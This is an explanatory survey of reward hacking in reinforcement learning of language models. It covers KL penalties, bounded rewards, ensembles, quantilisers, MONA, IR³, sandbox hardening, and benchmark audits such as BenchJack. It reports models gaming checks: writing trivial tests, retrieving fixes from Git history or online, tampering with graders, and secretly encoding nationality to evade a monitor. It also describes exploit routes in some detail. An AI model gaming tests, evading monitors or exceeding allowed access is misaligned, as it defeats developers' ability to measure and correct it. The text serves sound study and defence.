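A KL penalty heavily penalises frequent changes to the policy's behaviour but only lightly penalises rare ones. This becomes a problem if a few rare answers get enormous proxy scores. A reward distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a very high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

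Suppose the starting model gives an answer with a proxy score above x with probability 1/x², and the trained policy raises that probability to 10/x. These rare answers then add about 10 points to the average proxy reward, whatever x is. The KL cost is approximately

(10/x) × log(10x).

For x = 1,000, this is 0.09 nats, and for x = 1,000,000, it is 0.00016 nats. In the second case, the policy behaves like the starting model in all but one of every 100,000 answers, so its true quality has hardly changed even though its proxy reward is much higher.

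The trick doesn't work with a light tail. If scores above x had probability e^(−x), gaining the same 10 points would require about 10 nats however large x was. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that the quality of possible answers has no upper bound.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found in 1 percent of its answers would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

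This is reassuring about those two models, but later reward models may have heavier tails. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low KL exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the KL. They are more worried about training that holds the KL to a fixed target, because the policy then has to gain reward without increasing the KL, and making rare exploits more extreme may be the easiest way to do that. However, the reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, which they say is probably untrue in practice.

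### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Capping the reward removes its heavy upper tail. A designer can lower every score above a chosen maximum to that maximum, or pass each score r through a function such as 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), which always gives a value between 0 and 1. This function turns a score of 3 into 0.95 and a score of 20 into almost exactly 1, so an extremely high score is worth hardly more than a good one.

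The cap must apply to each answer's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average reward makes matters worse. Rare exploits can push the average close to the cap. The policy can then gain only by reducing its KL divergence from the starting model, so it does best by behaving like that model the rest of the time.

Squashing the score weakens the training signal at the top. An improvement from 5 to 6 points raises the squashed score by only 0.004, so training does little to turn very good answers into excellent ones. A bound also can't stop an exploit that earns an ordinary full mark. In the booking task, the function with stored answers earns 1, the same as a correct function.

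*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several limits on a 7-billion-parameter policy, again using a gold reward as the measure of truth. Clipping the reward raised the gold score from 3.52 to 3.72, and a KL penalty raised it to 3.78. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from 1.86 to 1.48 with clipping and to 1.42 with the penalty, so most of it remained in both cases. In a separate safety test, the model with the KL penalty refused 88.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 89.8 percent after ordinary training.

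### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

A designer can train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. The cautious version uses the lowest score:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ).

Another version takes the average score and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between reward models. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and a padded one 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The padded answer has the higher average (0.68 against 0.65), but the honest one has the higher minimum (0.60 against 0.30).

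This works only because the third model sees through the padding. If it had learned the same preference for length and gave 0.88, the padded answer would win under either rule. Models trained on the same labels from similar starting points are likely to share such errors. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

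With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40 percent, and adding more cannot bring the reduction above 50 percent. Varying the data, raters or base models may help more than adding copies.

Aouad and colleagues cite several earlier papers as evidence that ensembles and similar cautious scoring can reduce over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles need more computing power as the number of models grows, and Beigi and colleagues consider the requirement high for large language models. Worst-case scoring also sacrifices some capability, because reward models tend to disagree about anything unfamiliar, including an unusually good answer.

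### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

For an agent that acts in the world, the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of its actions in each situation with those under the starting policy. A small change in the policy can have large consequences but add little to this penalty. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 moves per trip, and its starting policy turns into a private garden at the first junction on 1 percent of trips. After training, it turns in on every trip but otherwise moves as the starting policy would, so it spends nearly all its time in a place it rarely entered before. The KL at the junction is log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the average over all 1,000 moves is only 0.0046 nats.

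An occupancy-based penalty compares how often the two policies visit each situation. Here the trained robot spends about 100 times as much time in the garden, so the KL between the two patterns of visits is about 4.6 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in occupancy instead. The distinction matters most for agents acting in an environment. When a language model writes a single answer, each situation is just the text so far, and the total KL of its word choices already equals the KL between the two policies' distributions of finished answers.

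The designer must estimate how often each policy visits each situation, which is much harder than comparing action probabilities. The penalty also discourages useful work in new places, such as a delivery to a street the robot has never visited. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a KL penalty on occupancy also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the probability ratio, may help here. In the heavy-tail example above, it stays at about 100 while the KL falls towards zero.

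### Quantilisers and softer selection

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 as an alternative to always choosing the option with the highest score. A quantiliser ranks the starting policy's possible behaviours by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the starting policy causes some disaster once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1 percent causes it at most once in 10,000, however highly the proxy scores it.

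The same bound limits what a quantiliser can achieve. With q = 1 percent, a brilliant solution that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 attempts will appear at most once in 100. The guarantee is also weak against common exploits. If one starting answer in 1,000 is an exploit and the proxy ranks every exploit at the top, a tenth of the quantiliser's answers will be exploits at q = 1 percent, and all of them will be at q = 0.1 percent.

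Kwa and colleagues analysed a rule closely related to the quantiliser that accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, raising the threshold eventually leaves the accepted answers no better on average than the starting model's. A very selective quantiliser would have the same problem.

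Soft best-of-n selection avoids always taking the top score by drawing one of n candidates with probability proportional to e^(b × score). With b = 2, a candidate scoring 0.9 is 1.2 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.8, and with b = 16, it is 5 times as likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with 75 candidates in each of 60 cases. When b was too high, selection favoured candidates with overestimated scores, and when it was too low, useful information in the scores was wasted. No setting was best for both measures of performance under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the remedy modest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting for a given case,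 and reports better results than ordinary selection with little extra computation.

### Shortening the horizon

Some exploits take two or more steps, in which an early step makes a later reward easier to earn. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write trivial ones and then pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later.

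Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose valid tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial, and the code written afterwards earns 0.6 on average against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 2 rather than 1.6. MONA leaves out the later reward for the code and adds the overseer's approval to the reward for the tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 for approval and trivial ones 0.2, the totals are 1.8 and 1.2, so MONA favours thorough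 tests. Approval is a form of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which policy is best.

Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model from Google. The agent was rewarded first for writing correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and then for writing code that passed them. Over ten runs, the agent with ordinary training earned high reward, but its code did poorly on separate high-quality tests because it had learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote much better programs.

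In a second task, the same model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor checked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training led the model to encode the nationality secretly in the rewritten application. In a small grid world, an ordinarily trained agent blocked a camera to collect the reward for one block twice. MONA prevented the multi-step exploits in all three settings, and even noisy approval could work well. But when approval depended on actual outcomes, the exploits could return, because an early action could again earn credit for its later effects.

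The language model tasks had only two steps each, so they don't show how MONA would perform on long projects. The method also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as flattering a user, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who gives approval.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. It might never learn anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value experts recognised only afterwards. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they considered the harm from such strategies limited. They meant it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents makes it harder to defend their judgement that the harm was limited, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

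### Removing the exploited part of a reward

These limits restrain good and bad changes alike. IR³, which Beigi and colleagues proposed in February 2026, is designed to find the part of a learned reward that the policy exploits and to train without it. It works on a finished model and doesn't need access to the original reward model.

The researchers collected answers to the same prompts from the language model Llama-2-7B and from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a separate reward network, with 98 million parameters, to tell the trained model's answer apart from four of the original model's answers. The network's score shows what the reinforcement learning had favoured. It ranked answers much as the actual reward models did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89.

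Next, a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, split each score into a sum:

score = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant,

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the answer and ωᵢ is how much it counts.

People must supply about 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked, meaning answers with high scores and bad behaviour, before the method can identify which features are exploits. A feature counts as exploited if it raises the score on these answers and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured length, this test picked out 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

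Beigi and colleagues then trained the policy further in three ways. Training on the remaining features alone raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.21. Adding a penalty for the exploited features raised it to 4.38 and cut the gap between proxy and gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In a separate test of excessive caution, the penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Capping the exploited part with a constraint, as in constrained reinforcement learning, did about as well as the penalty.

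These gains are several times larger than those from clipping or a KL penalty, and the researchers report that general capabilities stayed within 3 percent of the original model's. But the comparison favours IR³, because only IR³ had labelled examples of the faults it was meant to remove. The tests also covered only kinds of hacking the researchers already knew about. A policy could still exploit a feature absent from the examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the need for examples limits the method's use against unexpected exploits.

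## Closing shortcuts in the task environment

Accurate tests can reward a policy that hasn't learned to do the task. Suppose a policy has to fix a bug that the project's programmers fixed last year, and their fix is still on the disk. If the policy finds the fix and copies it, the code is correct and passes even perfect tests. The update then reinforces searching the disk. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* treats this as a false positive in the policy's behaviour, because the tests check only the final code and not how the policy arrived at it.

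The environment can also let a policy change the check itself, as the booking task did by leaving its test file editable. Better tests wouldn't help in either case. Designers instead use hardening, which means changing an environment or grader so that known shortcuts no longer work.

### How answers end up in the environment

Tasks built from old bug reports are prone to leaks because the fix already exists. Developers usually copy the whole project, including its history in Git, the system programmers use to record every version of their code, and then reset the files to the version before the fix.

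Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* why resetting the project or deleting a branch can leave the fix behind. Git stores each version separately and uses names, such as branches, to point to versions. Both actions change only the names, so the later versions stay in storage until a separate clean-up removes them. By default, that clean-up keeps recent material and anything still listed in Git's log of past positions. Developers therefore have to remove the names, clear the log and force the clean-up.

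The answer may also be outside the version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied the required function from leftover build files or from a second copy of the source code in a neighbouring folder. The developers removed these copies, along with installed versions of the project and any history that contained the fix. They also isolated the test files and restored them so a model's edits couldn't affect its score.

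A leak can make a model look much better than it is. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend to about 64 percent, which would have topped the leaderboard. Scores on other benchmarks did not jump, so the developers suspected an exploit and soon found one. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found the full project history in the same benchmark's environments. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used it to read the answer in more than 12 percent of the rollouts that Datacurve reviewed, while most models had not.

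### Matching repairs to defects

| Defect | Repair |
|---|---|
| The policy can interfere with the grading program | Run the grader outside the sandbox, the isolated system where the policy works |
| The policy can edit tests or scoring files | Make the files read-only, or restore clean copies before scoring |
| Missing or malformed output escapes a bad score | Parse output strictly and fail closed, so that anything invalid scores 0 |
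| The policy can invent the result of an earlier step | Recompute that result from the original inputs |
| The project's history contains the fix | Remove later versions from the names, logs and storage |
| The fix is available online | Cut network access or block requests for the fix |

Suppose a grader leaves out any task on which the policy runs out of time. A policy that solves 60 of 100 tasks and gives wrong answers to the other 40 scores 60 percent. If it stalls on those 40 instead, its score rises to 100 percent because only the 60 finished tasks count. A grader that fails closed counts the 40 timeouts as failures, so stalling does not raise the score.

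A grader can catch fabricated results by recomputing them. For example, a grader may check only that a report contains an accuracy figure between 0 and 1, which a policy can satisfy with an invented number. An invented number will almost always fail if the grader runs the submitted model on the data and compares the measured accuracy with the reported figure.

These repairs can also hinder honest work. Strict parsing can reject correct answers, and a policy without network access can't install a package it needs.

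### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested several of these repairs on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The benchmark has four families of tasks: processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or in a chain where later steps depend on earlier ones. Agents had 15 minutes per task, and their instructions didn't mention evaluation or monitoring.

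Every run received separate scores for correctness and integrity. For correctness, the grader recomputed the answer on data that the agent couldn't see. For integrity, rules checked the log of commands and file changes for six kinds of exploit: using leaked information, tampering with the evaluation, skipping or faking steps, gaming the output format, fitting the answer to visible checks, and disrupting the grader. A run could be correct and still count as an exploit, as when OpenAI's o3 copied the answer from a file of grading data instead of filtering a 50-megabyte log as the task required.

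The table shows each model's success rate and its exploit rate on standard and harder versions of the tasks.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
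| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The large gap between their exploit rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but their later training also differed in other ways.

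The harder tasks had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same, and concludes that models turn to them when honest work becomes harder. That conclusion is plausible, but the harder tasks also contained more decoys, which the benchmark's file-access policy lists among the material an agent might exploit. The harder tasks may therefore have also offered more opportunities for exploits.

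Exploits also became more common in longer chains. The rate was low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The rate would rise somewhat even if the agents' behaviour didn't change, because a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. If each step had a 1.5 percent chance of an exploit, 3.0 percent of two-step chains and 7.3 percent of five-step chains would contain at least one.

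Thaman says the jump occurs because the fifth step is the first that the grader judges on hidden data, so agents can no longer check their own work. However, each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five is about five chains out of 65, too few to establish a jump.

### What hardening achieved

Thaman compared the ordinary environment with one that combined four groups of repairs. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Thaman also tested each group separately.

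| Repairs | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| File names or codes that change with every run | 5.2% | 20% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% | 37% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

If the four groups of repairs removed exploits independently of each other, together they would leave 6.5 × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 = 1.3 percent. The measured rate was slightly lower, so the repairs worked well together, and no single group came close to that rate alone.

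The 6.5 percent baseline doesn't match the results for individual models, which average 4.6 percent on standard tasks. The appendix repeats the 6.5 percent without explaining the difference. Harder tasks average 9.2 percent, so a mixture of about 58 percent standard and 42 percent harder tasks would give 6.5 percent. But that many harder tasks would probably have lowered the baseline success rate, which is 83.2 percent, almost the same as the 83.1 percent average in the table of individual models. A fall from 4.6 to 0.8 percent would still remove more than four-fifths of the exploits, so the mismatch casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction.

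Other details reduce confidence in the exact figures. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 observations per model, or about 70 per task family, so a single exploit should give a family rate of about 1.4 percent, but the paper lists family rates as low as 0.3 percent. The paper also says in one place that grading always ran outside the sandbox and in another that the ordinary environment kept the grading scripts alongside the agent's files, which makes it hard to tell what the most effective group of repairs changed.

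The rules that detected exploits may also have missed some. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had flagged and found three mistakes, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. With a sample that small, up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain an exploit, which is as high as the baseline rate. The study has only one author and has not yet been replicated. It provides good evidence that simple repairs block many known exploits, but the 88 percent figure is less certain.

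### Shortcuts the policy goes looking for

Thaman's agents had no network access, so they could use only what was already in the sandbox. The Qwen Team distinguishes such leaks built into the environment from shortcuts that a policy seeks out, such as looking up the original fix online. The team had already removed later versions from project histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review of rollouts by a Qwen-Turbo model to measure how often each kind of behaviour occurred and how often the rollouts that showed it passed the tests.

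| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| **Built into the environment** | | |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
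| **Sought out by the policy** | | |
| Fetching the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up details of the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Rollouts that used the built-in routes passed less often than average, while those that fetched the solution passed 12 points more often. The Qwen Team concludes that hardening removed much of the reward for known leaks but can't eliminate shortcuts the policy searches for. The team therefore added a monitor that inspects each rollout during training.

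A shortcut can still help a policy when the attempts that use it have a below-average pass rate, because policies may use it mainly on hard tasks. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at easy tasks without using the project's history, and 90 pass. It also makes 100 attempts at hard tasks and searches the history in half of them. 25 of the 50 attempts with a search pass, compared with 10 of the 50 without one. Attempts that search the history have a 50 percent pass rate, below the overall 62.5 percent, but searching raises the chance of solving a hard task from 20 to 50 percent. Training compares rollouts on the same task, so it would reinforce the search.

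The categories also include behaviour that may be harmless. The category for changing the tests, for example, includes an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug. The table therefore shows where to look for exploits, but its percentages aren't exploit rates.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, measured how much retrieval contributes to a benchmark score. Cursor's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63 percent of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. According to the website gmagazine, an auditing agent reviewed 731 rollouts without knowing which had passed, and found that the fix had been looked up in the original project in 57 percent of them. The software company Hyrax (2026) dates the audit to 25 June and reports that the model's score fell from 87.1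 to 73.0 percent when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had a similar drop.

If 63 percent of the successes came from retrieval, retrieval accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking up the answer. It may have solved them honestly or remembered the fixes from training.

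Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a separate academic study of the same benchmark. In that study, one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after researchers closed the benchmark's leaks. Both comparisons suggest that leaks can change a score by more than the difference between competing models' scores, but neither measures what a model learns when it trains while the leaks are still open.

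### Does closing one route open another?

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the clearest case from training. Before training a coding model by reinforcement learning, the developers removed the branches, tags and links to online copies that the model might use to reach later versions of a project. Late in training, the model began to reconnect the project to its online copy or download the history again. The developers didn't want to cut off the network, because the model needed it to install packages and read documentation.

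They instead blocked any command that included both a network tool and a link to a project's online repository, and the model received a message that the action was prohibited. After inspecting rollouts by hand, they concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking. Meanwhile, the average rollout grew from 50 to 130 turns, which they attribute to the model learning to work on longer tasks.

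The policy seems to have switched to another shortcut after the first was closed, but the developers didn't run a comparison in which the first stayed open. They say the new behaviour appeared as the model became more capable, so it might have emerged anyway. The report gives no exploit rates before or after the blocker was added. The message about prohibited actions may also have contributed to the result. A rule that matches particular words can also miss a request phrased another way.

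Thaman's ablation shows little sign that agents switched to another exploit when repairs blocked their first choice. Each group of repairs reduced total exploitation by 20 to 42 percent, and the total would hardly have fallen if agents had simply switched. But the ablation tested finished models in short runs, so they had no chance to learn new exploits over thousands of rewarded attempts.

Gui tested whether models would search for existing answers in an environment designed to contain none. Nine models worked on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. Gui removed future versions from the project history, blocked the network and gave the models read-only access to files. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some tasks, often moving from the project's history to Git's internal storage and then to the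 rest of the disk. The searches were more common on harder tasks, and none occurred on two simple ones, one of which was correcting an email address in a comment.

Gui counted attempts to find the answer, which the sandbox blocked. In one run, a model remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. After several failed searches, it worked out a solution from the code. Hardening the environment can therefore force a model to do the work even if it doesn't stop the model from looking for shortcuts. Gui also cites audits in which cutting network access did not stop the attempts.

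Gui thinks the models learned to search while training in environments that leaked answers, but the study includes no training, so it can't confirm this. The study also counts some ambiguous behaviour. For example, it puts listing the computer's installed libraries in the most serious category, although a programmer might do that for ordinary reasons.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with flagged activity on only one task. That task concerned a build failure, and Gui considers inspecting installed packages normal engineering in such a case. Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models. Cursor's audit contradicts this. When the history and the web were open, the same model retrieved fixes in most of its successful solutions. The studies used different tasks and tools, so we can't tell from them why the model behaved differently. But a model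 that doesn't search for answers in a sealed environment may still use one that is easy to reach.

Failed searches matter outside training too. Gui points out that on a programmer's own computer, a search of the whole disk could reach other projects and login details. A sandbox can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

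## Checking tasks and graders before training

Hardening closes the shortcuts that designers know about. To find the others, designers can test each task before training. They give the grader work whose correct verdict they know, then have a person and an AI agent that looks for exploits attempt the task.

### Five acceptance checks

| Check | Required result | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
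|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes | Broken environments, tests that contradict each other | Tests that demand details peculiar to the reference |
| Empty submission | Fails | Graders that pass work by default | Graders that accept bad work but reject no work |
| Known wrong variants | All fail | Missing tests for mistakes the designers foresaw | Mistakes nobody foresaw |
| Blind solution by a second person | Passes | Unstated requirements, impossible tasks | Shortcuts that an honest person wouldn't look for |
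| Attack by an agent told to find flaws | Earns no reward | Exploits, including ones that combine several small flaws | Exploits that the agent lacks the skill or time to find |

Running the reference solution and an empty submission takes little effort and catches many faults. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model rewrite tests from SWE-bench Verified so that no correct program could pass. They then submitted the programmers' original fix and an empty patch, both of which should have failed. At least one of them passed 8.8 percent of the tests rewritten in one way and 3.4 percent of those rewritten in another, so they discarded those tests.

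Designers should test the grader with empty or broken submissions, including a missing file, a blank answer and a program that crashes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, turned any error during scoring into a missing score, which later code didn't treat as a failure.

For the booking task, the wrong variants would include a function that compares each booking only with the next, one that stores the sample answers and one that keeps cancelled bookings. Suppose the designers write ten such functions and the tests reject eight. The two that pass show which tests to add. The 20 percent pass rate doesn't estimate how many of the policy's wrong solutions the tests will accept, because the policy will make other mistakes, and in other proportions. A language model can supply variants that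 the designers wouldn't think of, as one did for *Arctic-SWE*.

Graders of short written answers also need to be tested on wrong answers. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some graders check only whether the right value appears somewhere in the answer, so an answer that lists many values can pass. Wang and colleagues recommend exact or nearly exact matching for short answers and testing the grader on inputs that should not match.

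The second person should get only what the policy gets, without the reference solution or any hidden tests. If this person writes "9:00" in the booking task and the test requires "09:00", the instruction is missing a requirement. A colleague who knows the company's usual time format might write "09:00" out of habit and not notice the omission. A failed attempt can also mean that the person made a mistake, so somebody has to read the attempt before changing the task.

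The attacking agent should know more than the policy will. It can read the grading code and look for weaknesses directly, while a policy may find the same weaknesses over thousands of attempts. The designers can confirm any exploit the agent produces by running it. After each repair, they should repeat all five checks, because a grader that rejects every submission would also block every exploit.

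### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100 percent on five of the benchmarks and roughly 100 percent on a sixth. It scored about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

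The team's paper, by Wang and colleagues, applies an automated auditor called BenchJack to ten benchmarks, a different set from April's eight. BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader reads anything a tested model could have influenced. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, such as answers the model can access and graders that execute submitted text as code. Finally, it builds an exploit and revises it to score on as many tasks as possible. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

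BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, the exploit worked on every database task but not on the whole collection. The nine included OSWorld, where April's exploit had scored only 73 percent. An attacker's low score may therefore reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the benchmark.

The most damaging flaws came from the basic design. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs the submitted patch and the tests in the same container. Before scoring, it restores the official test files but may leave other files that the patch added, and some of those can change the reported results. One such flaw exposes nearly every task. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that some may not be exploitable on their own.

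The audit doesn't measure how often ordinary models would find these flaws, because BenchJack studied the grading code and had instructions to attack it. The team also had another coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable.

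The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each were still exploitable, and BenchJack found no further exploits on WebArena or OSWorld. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they may have missed the same flaws. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that stayed secure after patching had strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured parsing of answers.

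*CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how the developers of a benchmark of offensive cyber skills used a checklist to revise their tasks. Agents' success rates fell after the developers closed shortcuts in the tasks.

The Berkeley team turned its findings into 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. Many are about the hardening measures that Thaman tested, such as grading outside the agent's container. Others are about whether the grading program actually calls its validation functions, and whether the designers have read the scoring code and considered, for each input, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

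### What a clean trial run proves

Designers can also let the policy attempt the tasks normally and inspect the rollouts for exploits. Suppose they find none in 100 independent trial runs. If the exploit rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03.

If 100 trial runs contain no exploits, they show with 95 percent confidence only that the exploit rate is below about 3 percent. If the policy tries an exploit in 0.1 percent of rollouts, 100 trial runs will miss it nine times in ten.

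Training makes far more attempts than a check beforehand does. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding problems for 400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems at every step, or 102,400 rollouts in all. If the policy tried an exploit in a constant 0.1 percent of those rollouts, it would try it about 100 times. Each success would also reinforce the exploit, so the actual number could be much higher.

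| Clean trial runs | Upper limit on exploit rate (95% confidence) | Attempts still possible in 102,400 rollouts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 307,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

Designers would need three times as many trial runs as the training run has rollouts to show that training would contain at most about one exploit attempt. An agent told to look for exploits needs far fewer runs. If it finds the same exploit in 5 percent of its tries, 59 tries give a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once.

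The calculation also treats all tasks alike. An overall rate of 0.1 percent could mean that one task in 50 has a flaw and the policy exploits it in 5 percent of its attempts at that task. A hundred trial runs spread over all the tasks would probably miss this flaw, but a hundred runs on the flawed task would almost certainly reveal it.

However, models don't always learn to use an available exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. For each type, the researchers built a flawed grader and compared its verdicts with those of a secure one. They also put hints in the problem descriptions so that models could deduce the exploits. They trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless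 they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest attempts that were wrong but passed weak tests.

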